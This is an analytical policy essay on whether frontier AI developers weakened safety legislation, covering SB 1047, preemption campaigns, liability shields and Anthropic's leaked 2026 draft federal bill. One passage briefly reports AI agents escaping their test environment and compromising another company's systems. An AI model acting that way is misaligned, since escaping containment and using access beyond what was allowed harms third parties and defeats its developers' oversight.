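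| Subject | Before August | Anthropic's request | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division | No new division; an existing agency took over some of its powers |
| Penalties before any harm | Available for breaches of the bill's duties | Almost none | Only where a threat to the public was imminent |
| Legal standard | Developers must give "reasonable assurance" of safety | Courts should consider a company's safety plan when they assess liability | Developers must take "reasonable care" |

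Wiener also replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones. He did not give Anthropic everything, but its letter and the amendments that followed are the best-documented case of a frontier developer changing the text of a safety bill. Pluribus News reported that several of the changes drew on feedback from AI experts, including Anthropic. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin credited the changes to conversations with industry, academics and the open-source community. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, so even the bill's strongest supporters were willing to defend the changes.

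Whether the changes harmed the public depends on how well a company responds to the threat of punishment after a disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The public should want it, because

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

which is twice the cost. But a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than $100 billion, however large the damages. For its owners, the precaution is worth only

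0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

so they would save money by skipping it. A regulator that could insist on the precaution beforehand would solve this problem, provided it knew which precaution to insist on. Anthropic's case was that in 2024 nobody knew this well enough to write it into law. Both arguments are sound, and they leave the value of the deleted clauses uncertain. By Carpenter and Moss's test, Anthropic acted deliberately and changed the bill, but it is much harder to establish that the change was against the public interest.

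After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill could "meaningfully improve" the prevention of serious risks from AI. One of the company's remaining complaints was that the agency inheriting the division's powers could set binding requirements for private auditors (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). Anthropic evidently wanted less enforcement before harm occurred than even the weakened bill contained.

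The amendments won over few opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the legislature for improving the bill but found "substantial problems with the underlying construct". Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress had already told the governor they would support a veto. The bill still passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and then the Senate by 29 to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

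Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public false confidence, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. These would be good reasons for a broader law, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also concentrated on large developers and required less of them. His stated reasons therefore probably do not explain the veto very well. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. But Newsom had reason to worry about the effect on California's economy even without lobbying. Pluribus News noted that the state was home to 35 of the world's 50 largest AI companies, and that he had already signalled he was uneasy about rules that might drive investment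 away.

### Amodei's account of the bill

Amodei described his part in these events in a December 2026 post, whose full text appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He recalls that Anthropic soon reached two conclusions about SB 1047. The first was that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company stopped opposing the bill, and that Anthropic was not yet large enough to count. The second was that every large company disliked this bill far more than it disliked legislation in general.

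For several weeks he spent hours a day on the bill while running a company of 500 people. He drafted several alternative structures for it, discussed them with Wiener's team and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade the other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks this almost succeeded, but the companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic did not believe it could support a weaker one. He says an investor made an extreme, mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. After Anthropic published its cautious letter of support, he phoned Newsom to repeat the company's position.

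Amodei has an obvious interest in this version, because if the original bill had no chance of becoming law, the deletions he asked for sacrificed no achievable rules. His prediction can't be checked, since Newsom never received the original bill, but the outcome fits it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly backed the amended bill, but the other large companies except Anthropic stayed opposed, and it failed. In the same post, Amodei says that SB 53's author also had to compromise until at least one large company besides Anthropic was no longer opposed. That bill became law, but it was also much milder, which could explain its success equally well.

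If Amodei is right, the large developers together could stop a frontier law in California even if it passed the legislature easily, as SB 1047 did. He would not call this capture. While working on the bill, he read public choice theory, the branch of economics that Stigler's work helped to found, and concluded that critics' application of regulatory capture to AI made almost no sense. That may be a fair reply to people who think safety laws are a plot against start-ups, but it does not address rule-weakening capture, and his own post is some of the best available evidence for that concern.

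### Campaigns for federal preemption

A company that opposes state laws can fight them one by one or ask Congress to override them all. In March 2025, when the White House invited advice on AI policy, OpenAI proposed relief from state rules for companies that voluntarily work with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to replace what it described as a patchwork of state rules on frontier models.

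In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing these duties without offering the public any federal protection in exchange. This is close to the preemption of state mortgage laws that Moss and Carpenter describe. The Senate removed the ban almost unanimously. Republican leaders tried to revive it in the annual defence bill that autumn, but failed.

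| Company | Position on preemption |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for relief from state laws in 2025; set out preemption in detail in its June 2026 proposal |
| Google | Asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models in 2025 |
| Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Lobbyists acting for them supported the ten-year ban, according to the Financial Times |
| Anthropic | Opposed the ten-year ban; says federal law should mainly be a floor |

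In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and officials to look for ways to withhold federal money from states that kept them. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state regulation, which overstates it, since a president cannot repeal a state's laws. The threat of lawsuits or lost funding could still make state legislators more cautious, though it would be impossible to count the bills that nobody introduced as a result.

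In his December post, Amodei describes 2025 and 2026 as years of mostly defensive work, in which Anthropic spent heavily to stop several attempts at preemption. He admits that the preemption wording in Anthropic's own leaked draft bill was too broad. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic was also at odds with other big technology firms over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

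With the major exception of Anthropic, the companies united behind preemption, as Carpenter and Moss would expect of a campaign to weaken rules. The ten-year ban failed, so it is evidence only of what most of the companies wanted.

Some officials now repeat AI companies' arguments. Birhane and colleagues labelled mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 examples. They also recorded the arguments used to justify them. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. The innovation argument is also the usual one for preemption. Before discussion, the two people who labelled each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35, so the counts are rough. The researchers also took a quarter of the articles from a collection they had put together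 for its relevance to capture. Officials who repeat an industry's argument may also simply agree with it.

### Voluntary commitments

Companies can also try to make a law look unnecessary. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. Several then published if-then commitments, which say what safeguards the company will adopt if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works this way, with safety levels modelled on those of biology laboratories.

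Yew and Judge give the most developed argument that such measures weaken regulation. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing software, between using technology to avoid an existing law and using it to change a future one. A company does the first when, for example, it encrypts customers' data and then claims that privacy law no longer covers it. Yew and Judge put safety evaluations in the second group. In the loop they describe, companies present their tests as rigorous enough for the public to rely on, but present the science of testing as too young for detailed legislation. The companies then help pay for research to develop that science, which makes the voluntary system look more rigorous while there is still no binding law.

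OpenAI told the American government in 2023 that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent", and urged it to help develop them. When Anthropic announced its policy that year, it assured customers that the policy "will not alter current uses of Claude". Paid evaluators have been compared to the credit-rating agencies that gave banks flattering ratings before the financial crisis. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, finds that the vast majority of work labelled as safety has been voluntary and led by companies.

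Yew and Judge are less convincing on Anthropic. They quote Amodei as writing that the youth of the science is "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", but the quotation comes from his response to SB 1047, and that response ended in cautious support for a binding bill. Yew and Judge describe a function that safety evaluations can serve, but they do not claim that the evaluations are useless or that companies invented them to prevent legislation. They also do not identify a law that would have passed without the evaluations.

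Later events provide mixed evidence. California and New York turned voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties, so the companies' promises gave legislators something to copy. But SB 53 keeps a form of the self-regulation it was supposed to replace, because it largely lets each large developer decide what its framework will contain, including which abilities count as dangerous. A company can now be fined for breaking its own published rules, but it has little to fear if those rules are undemanding.

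Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, worries about the opposite result, that large AI companies could capture safety rules and entrench themselves at the expense of smaller developers. Metcalf considers safety rules especially easy to capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few companies dominate. In surveys, between 62% and 79% of people support regulating AI, so a company can attach a self-serving proposal to a popular cause. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. The veto of SB 1047 doesn't fit that definition, because it left no regulation to use. A legislator who listened only to Metcalf might drop a safety bill for fear of helping incumbents, which is the outcome Yew and Judge suspect incumbents want.

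### Who pays after a disaster

SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. SB 53 contains nothing similar. When Wiener announced its main provisions, he ended one message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Late amendments weakened the bill further. One dropped the requirement that developers publish assessments of the risks from their internal use of their models, leaving only confidential summaries for the state, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill outright, and three more opposed it unless amended. The record does not link either change to a particular company.

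When a safety law omits liability, victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but a liability shield can block those suits. In April 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophes such as the deaths of 100 people, provided they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims of ordinary carelessness would have lost their claims in exchange for reports that California already required. Anthropic opposed the bill. Among the state bills, it is the clearest example of a frontier developer asking for less responsibility than existing law imposes.

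### The case for light early rules

Developers who resist detailed rules have a serious argument, and Amodei gives the best evidence for it from Anthropic's own safety policy. When the company set itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, he writes, 95% of its compliance work was likely to go to requirements that mattered very little. It also found that some of the biggest risks were not on the list. He says this happened several times. Anthropic could rewrite its policy, but a legislature would have to pass a new statute, and by then an industry of consultants might depend on the old one.

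Dickinson makes the same point about agencies, which have to guess where a fast-moving technology is going. American procedures for changing a regulation have become so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid using them, so a bad guess can last for many years. On this view, a weak early law may serve the public better than a strong one, and a company that asks for a weak law is not necessarily asking for a favour.

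The 95% is Amodei's own estimate of work that outsiders cannot inspect. A company that can rewrite its policy when it learns something can also do so when a competitor is about to release a better model. His argument supports only some of what the industry has asked for. It is a reason to avoid long lists of required tests, but not to keep officials from seeing a company's results, which is how they would learn which tests to require. The ten-year ban would have committed the whole country to a guess made in 2025, and his argument does not justify it.

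The argument that the risks are still too unclear for detailed rules is hardest to use against liability. Legislators can make developers pay for harm caused by their carelessness without knowing in advance whether it will come from a pathogen, a cyberattack or something nobody has thought of. The threat of liability is too small a deterrent for the very worst disasters, as the $1 trillion example shows, but it does not go out of date. Someone who opposes detailed rules because the risks are unclear should therefore be fairly comfortable with liability. Anthropic was consistent in this respect in 2024, when it asked California to rely less on prescription and more on responsibility for harm. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and later supported the Illinois shield, which uncertainty about the risks cannot justify.

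## What does Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026 show?

Outsiders seldom see the text that companies privately give lawmakers, so most evidence about who weakened a bill is indirect. Anthropic's draft is an exception. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential federal AI safety bill that the company had written and shared with a few congressional offices. The bill turned the framework Amodei had announced in June into legislative language. Safety advocates criticised it all weekend, and by the following Tuesday a developer known for promoting safety was on the defensive, as Gold reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026). Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft, and in December Amodei said he had not read it.

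The critics compared the draft with Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act of July, which had three sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a uniform national standard and quotes one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, calling it "not perfect." LegiScan lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

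The table compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act. The entries for the draft are based on two accounts of it, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The entries for the FRONTIER Act are based on the bill published by the US House of Representatives.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
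|---|---|---|
| Harm at stake | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same |
| Source of the danger | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control | These, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes by a model acting without human oversight |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The Commerce Secretary |
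| Court's role | Decides every question without deference to the department | Can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful |
| Other federal officials | May not suspend a model | May not restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk |
| Evaluators | Register, and can certify themselves | Need a licence from the department |
| Federal standards | The department has no power to set them | The department must set them, and review those for developers every year |
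| State law | Overrides rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting; bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides rules on the same three subjects |

### How much harm is enough?

The threshold of $1 billion or 50 people drew much criticism. 虎嗅网's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, argues that no publicly known AI accident has been that bad, so the government could almost never use its power. But the draft's threshold applies to the harm a model threatens to cause, so a model that gave an amateur working instructions for a pathogen could qualify before anyone had died. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, so the threshold can't explain why the draft is weaker than that act.

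Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics in a post on X, writing that the figure came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes the post at length and disputes it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He answers that the figure was always a compromise between people who wanted it lower and an industry that wanted it higher, and that the balance of power has since changed.

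According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before August 24. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hashim thinks the timing makes the draft worse, because the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had worked out their text when far fewer politicians cared about AI safety. A company that wanted strong rules could have asked for more in October than the sponsors had in July, but Anthropic asked for less.

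Anthropic's draft has a narrower list of dangers. If Stanciuc's summary is exact, the draft would not let the government block a model that helped someone make a nerve agent, however many people the model endangered. Neither text lets the government block a model over job losses, deepfakes or discrimination.

### Who has to win the argument first?

The bills differ most in what happens while a model's danger is still in dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both in an emergency. After the order is issued, the developer can demand a hearing, where the department must show adequate evidence. The provisional order lasts at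 most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. Courts cannot intervene before a final order, except on constitutional grounds.

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop anything, and it would have to make its own case, separate from an evaluator's findings. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, has released a model. Government biologists put the chance that someone will use it for a mass-casualty attack in the next month at 5%, while Halden's scientists put it at 0.1%. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary take the model offline, and a judge would later ask only whether the decision was reasonable and lawful. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay on sale until a judge had decided whether the government's biologists or Halden's scientists were right.

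Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the campaign group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. This criticism is fair but probably not decisive, because the department would have to prove that the danger was grave to get an order, so the judge would hear about it anyway. Still, a list containing only the harms of an order would push a hesitant judge towards refusing one. Like Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act takes a model's benefits into account, since it defines adequate safety by whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

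Cimino defended the requirement to go to court. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take the model down first and argue afterwards. He added that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. That helps Cimino a little, because it shows that going to court can be fast if the statute lets the judge act before hearing from the company.

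In early December, Amodei gave a more interesting defence in the post that also described his work on SB 1047. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) carries a Chinese translation. He argues that an agency with unlimited discretion over releases may approve models too easily, because it never has to develop a disciplined procedure. An agency that has to justify itself to a court tends to be more rigorous, so a rule that sounds lax can be strict in practice, and vice versa.

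This seems plausible as a general observation about agencies, though Amodei names no agency that behaves this way. It is an incomplete defence of the draft, because the FRONTIER Act does not give the Secretary unlimited discretion. The Secretary has to explain each final order in writing, apply any testing methods the department has published, and defend the order in court if the developer sues. A judge who reviews an order after 45 days can also discipline an agency. Anthropic's draft adds that the developer keeps selling the model in the meantime and that the judge need not give any weight to the government's experts.

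Charlie Bullock of LawAI had a more mixed view of the draft than Calvin did. He saw improvements in it, and he saw a reason to limit the executive's power, because the government had forced Anthropic's best models offline that summer and later relented.

### Evaluators and standards

Bullock's main complaint was about the evaluators. Both bills require outside organisations to assess the largest developers for catastrophic risk and to tell the government within 72 hours if they find an imminent danger. But Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify their own competence. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

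If one evaluator wants eight weeks and access to everything, and another promises to finish in a week, a developer that hires the second can release its model seven weeks sooner. Even a conscientious developer would feel pressure to do the same if its rivals had all hired the quick one. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator must get its methods approved before it can work. Being lenient also puts its licence at risk, because it must lose the licence if models it passed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

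The FRONTIER Act has weaknesses here too. A licensed evaluator is immune from almost any lawsuit over a catastrophe, and victims would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The licence also depends on a political appointee, who could favour friendly evaluators. The two bills have similar rules on payment. Anthropic's draft lets a developer pay its evaluator as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result, and the FRONTIER Act says the same about a separate yearly audit.

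The draft's lack of standards is more serious than any of this. According to Hashim, it never lets the Commerce Department define a competent evaluation or a safe model. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, gives the department 180 days to write minimum requirements. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress overrides so many state laws, it should at least set federal rules "that can evolve in time".

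Anthropic's own past arguments make this omission hard to defend. Amodei has long warned that detailed requirements in a statute go out of date, and the usual solution is an agency that can revise them. The draft avoided detailed requirements but gave the agency no power to add any. One could reply, with Dickinson, that agencies are also slow and that evaluators could improve their methods without permission. But no official could require them to do so.

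Hashim also credits the draft with real improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including good provisions on developers' security and others that address containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. A company trying only to strip the bill of substance would have had little reason to add them.

### State law

Both texts would bar states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones on the subjects covered. They would override the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois frontier law, but leave child safety to the states. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June discussion draft of the FRONTIER Act limited preemption to three years, but the July bill sets no end date.

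Anthropic's draft goes further and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court to restrict a frontier model. He is probably right, but how much harder is less clear, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mainly on fines, and a state judge who wanted to suspend a model today would have to find grounds in more general law.

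The clauses do more harm together than separately, because if neither the Commerce Department nor the states can set standards, only a new act of Congress can make the rules stricter, and Congress has not yet passed any such act. Hashim calls this indefensible for Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be fully capable of improving itself next year.

### What Anthropic took back

In his October post, Cimino conceded more on preemption than on any other issue. He called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also restated Anthropic's position since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz replied that the draft did not set such a standard. Judging by the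 clauses on evaluators and standards, he was right, so the draft did not meet Anthropic's own condition for preemption.

Amodei went further in December and accepted responsibility for two mistakes. He wrote that Anthropic should not have packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and that the preemption clauses were too broad. He said some congressional offices had asked to see the June framework in legislative form, and he told his staff to go ahead because he wanted to show that the company was serious. He said he had not read the draft because it was not a major push to pass a law. For a major push, as with SB 1047, he said he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

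The admission is embarrassing for a chief executive, which makes it easier to believe. But it is only a partial explanation, because someone at Anthropic still wrote a clause about state courts, and the company sent it to people who write laws. Amodei insists in the same post that Anthropic advocates the same things in private as in public, yet by his own account the private text went further on preemption than he wanted. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had said that many companies are less supportive of regulation in private. The draft is a documented case that partly fits that description, whether the cause was policy or carelessness.

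Neither Cimino nor Amodei backed down on the role of the courts. Cimino said he was open to discussing how much the department should have to prove, and Amodei argued that going to court might produce stricter decisions. The positions a company still defends after a bad week are probably a better guide to its preferences than the ones it drops.

### Three explanations

Critics and defenders have explained the draft as a product of Anthropic's commercial interest, its fear of a hostile government, or the demands of bargaining. Each explanation predicts somewhat different clauses.

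虎嗅网 gives the fullest commercial explanation. It argues that established developers could adapt to the rules cheaply, while latecomers would have to pay for safety teams, outside evaluations and reports. Anthropic could then use its reputation for safety to win sales, for example when governments write such requirements into contracts. The article also links the draft to Anthropic's plans to go public, because investors pay more for a company with less political risk.

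The draft bill does not fit well with the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden latecomers. A company with that aim would have required expensive evaluations from a few approved firms, but the draft would allow cheap ones from anyone who registered. The thresholds that 虎嗅网 cites, which only about five companies exceed, come from the June framework. A bill meant to impress investors in the share sale would have been more useful if Anthropic had made it public, and there is no evidence that Anthropic chose the date on which Politico published it.

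Commercial interest explains the draft much better if the aim was to keep the rules light. Suppose a blocked model brought in a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $68 billion a year. A 45-day order under the FRONTIER Act would then cost

0.25 × $68 billion × 45/365 ≈ $2.1 billion

and no judge could normally hear the company's complaint until the end. Any developer would prefer a procedure in which the government has to win first. The same interest explains the easygoing evaluators and the ban on state suspensions.

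Anthropic also had better reason than most companies to fear officials. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. 虎嗅网 traces that dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for surveillance and lethal weapons. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. A company in that position would ask for a judge who owes the Commerce Department no deference. It might also distrust a licensing scheme that let the same department choose its evaluators.

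There are two reasons to doubt that this explanation is complete. First, the clause that looks most like protection for Anthropic from the White House had appeared three months earlier in the rival FRONTIER Act, which bars every federal official, including the President, from restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. Second, Cimino wrote that the blocking power would not replace export controls, which the government had used against Anthropic in June. If he is right, the draft would have left the company exposed to the same action again.

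Fear of the Trump administration explains the ban on state suspensions even less well. A developer with that fear had no need to take this power from California, where it had supported the main frontier law. If fear had been the only motive, one would expect the draft to make federal powers weak and state powers strong, but it weakened both. The remaining explanations are commercial interest and haste, which is Amodei's explanation.

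The bargaining explanation is that Anthropic may have offered preemption to win over members of Congress who, according to Cimino, are very reluctant to pass a law that doesn't constrain regulation somewhere. But the FRONTIER Act contained preemption and had three Republican sponsors, so it is hard to see which votes the extra concessions were meant to win. Mowshowitz argues that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for, and that they will treat it as an anchor. A developer that wanted strict rules and expected to compromise would have started with something stricter than the bill already in committee. Amodei says the draft was only one piece of a longer process, not an opening position for negotiations over a 2027 law.

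No single motive explains the whole bill. For the most important clause, the motive is unclear from the text, since a company that fears officials and a company that wants to protect its sales would both want a judge to decide first. Fear of the government seems the more likely reason for the refusal of deference, given that summer's events. The state clause and the self-certified evaluators look more like an industry request for lighter rules, or the work of people who did not think hard about what they were giving away.

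### Does it count as capture?

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the leaked draft does not show regulatory capture, because policy did not change. No member of Congress has introduced the draft, the FRONTIER Act has not changed to resemble it, and Anthropic withdrew its support for the broadest clauses within days of publication. At most, the draft was an attempt at capture that would weaken the rules, the opposite of what Sacks had accused the company of.

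Whether the draft counts even as attempted capture depends on what it is compared with. Federal law currently requires no outside evaluation of frontier models, so a legislator who expected nothing else to pass could reasonably have seen the draft as progress, even though states would lose powers. Compared with the FRONTIER Act, it would have been a step back on evaluators, standards and emergency powers. Carpenter and Moss also require intent to serve the industry at the public's expense. Anthropic circulated the text deliberately, but a sincere worry that officials would abuse a blocking power also concerns the public interest, because a court that stopped a vindictive Secretary would protect Anthropic's customers as well as its shareholders.

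The draft is better evidence of how developers influence legislation than of whether Anthropic is worse than its rivals. Congressional offices asked a developer for legislative language, its staff supplied it, and the people it would affect learned of it only because someone gave it to a newspaper. They then found the self-certification clause and the state-court clause within a weekend. Other developers may well have sent Congress drafts that haven't leaked, and those could be weaker. If a bill in the next Congress requires judges to decide without deferring to the Commerce Department, anyone can compare it with the October text and ask its sponsor where the wording came from.

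## Have developers proposed rules that cost them something?

Anthropic presents itself, in Hashim's words, as the company that will "take costly actions" for safety, and its leaked draft made that harder to believe. Economists have a test for such claims that goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 paper on job markets. An employer cannot see an applicant's ability, but a degree is good evidence of it if less able people would find the degree too hard to get. By the same reasoning, a developer's support for a rule is evidence of sincerity only if a purely self-interested company would not have supported it.

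Such a company would compare what it stands to gain and lose:

gain from support = q × (R − C) + G − H

Here q is how much the company's support raises the chance that the rule becomes law. R is the profit the company makes because the rule burdens its rivals. C is what the rule costs the company, beyond what it already spends and what some other law would have cost it anyway. G is the goodwill it earns from customers, staff and legislators by publicly supporting the rule, and H is the hostility it attracts.

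Endorsing a bill that cannot pass costs a developer little, however demanding the bill is. Suppose a bill would cost a developer $100 million and bring it $20 million at its rivals' expense, for a net loss of $80 million. Suppose also that the developer would earn $5 million in goodwill by endorsing the bill and would provoke no hostility. If the bill is nearly hopeless and the endorsement raises its chances by one percentage point, the expected loss is $800,000 and the company comes out $4.2 million ahead. If the endorsement raises its chances by 30 points, the expected loss is $24 million, and a self-interested company would keep quiet.

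The goodwill a developer earns from responsible practices may be substantial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He offers this as evidence that good behaviour spreads through an industry, and it may well do so. It also means that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire people its competitors want, which partly offsets some of its apparent sacrifices.

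The effect on rivals matters as much as the cost to the proposer:

| | Rivals pay about the same, or less | Rivals pay more |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer pays little** | Cheap talk, which reveals little about motive | What a company trying to raise barriers would propose |
| **Proposer pays a lot** | The best evidence of sincerity | Unclear, because the proposer may still profit if prices rise by more than its costs |

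Legislators have to take some of a developer's technical advice on trust, so it helps them to know whether the company has ever recommended something it would rather not do. Such a recommendation suggests the company is sincere, though the rule it proposes may still be a bad one.

### State safety laws

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the legislature's final vote, when its support could still affect the outcome. But Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and other frontier developers already did, such as publishing a safety framework. If compliance takes ten people and $4 million a year, as assumed earlier, most of that money was probably already in Anthropic's budget. The full $4 million was less than a thousandth of the company's revenue, then running at about $5 billion a year.

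Anthropic also argued in its announcement that without a law, competition could tempt developers to disclose less. A company might say this sincerely, or because it already disclosed and wanted its rivals to keep bearing the same burden. Google and OpenAI had also published frameworks, so the law did not burden them much more than it burdened Anthropic. On the grid, the endorsement is close to cheap talk, except that it drew hostility from David Sacks.

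New York's RAISE Act is even weaker evidence. In June 2025, just after the legislature passed a stricter version, Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it as too broad and a risk to smaller companies. Anthropic supported the law that December, after Governor Hochul secured an agreement to bring it closer to California's. OpenAI also supported it then, although the company's president was helping to fund a super PAC that was attacking the law's sponsor. Companies with such different records both supported the law, so their support is not much evidence about either of them.

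Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic also supported, requires annual audits of developers' safety practices by independent outsiders (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires such audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

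A $5 million audit would cost Anthropic about 0.007% of its annual revenue, and would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 1%. Reed (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* that critics complained the law "picks winners". The complaint has some merit for medium-sized developers but little for start-ups, because the law is aimed at large companies. The auditor's fee is also the smallest part of what a developer could lose from an audit, because a bad report could frighten customers. Anthropic accepted that risk along with its competitors.

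The Massachusetts Senate's proposal for outside evaluations every four months is the most informative of these measures because the large developers disagreed about it. Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI over the proposal, according to The Information. The schedule is stricter than anything Anthropic had proposed for itself. In its June framework, Anthropic called for a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder, and for regular use of an outside evaluator.

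Three evaluations a year at $5 million each would cost $15 million, which is very little for Google, so its objection is unlikely to be about fees. It may object to the delay or to what evaluators might publish, both of which Anthropic would also face. Or it may object to having different rules in every state.

Anthropic risked less by supporting this strict state rule than it seems. The company had already invited in outside evaluators, so it could expect to adapt faster than a rival that had not. Its leaked draft of a federal law would also have overridden the state rule, though Anthropic has since promised to narrow that part of the draft.

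### Chips and Chinese customers

Export controls on advanced chips are the clearest example of a policy that hurts Anthropic's rivals far more than Anthropic. Anthropic buys computing power and does not sell chips, so it loses no sales when Nvidia cannot ship to China. The controls slow down Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose cheap open-weight models compete with Claude, and may leave more chips for American buyers. A company in Anthropic's position would support them even if it cared only about its profits.

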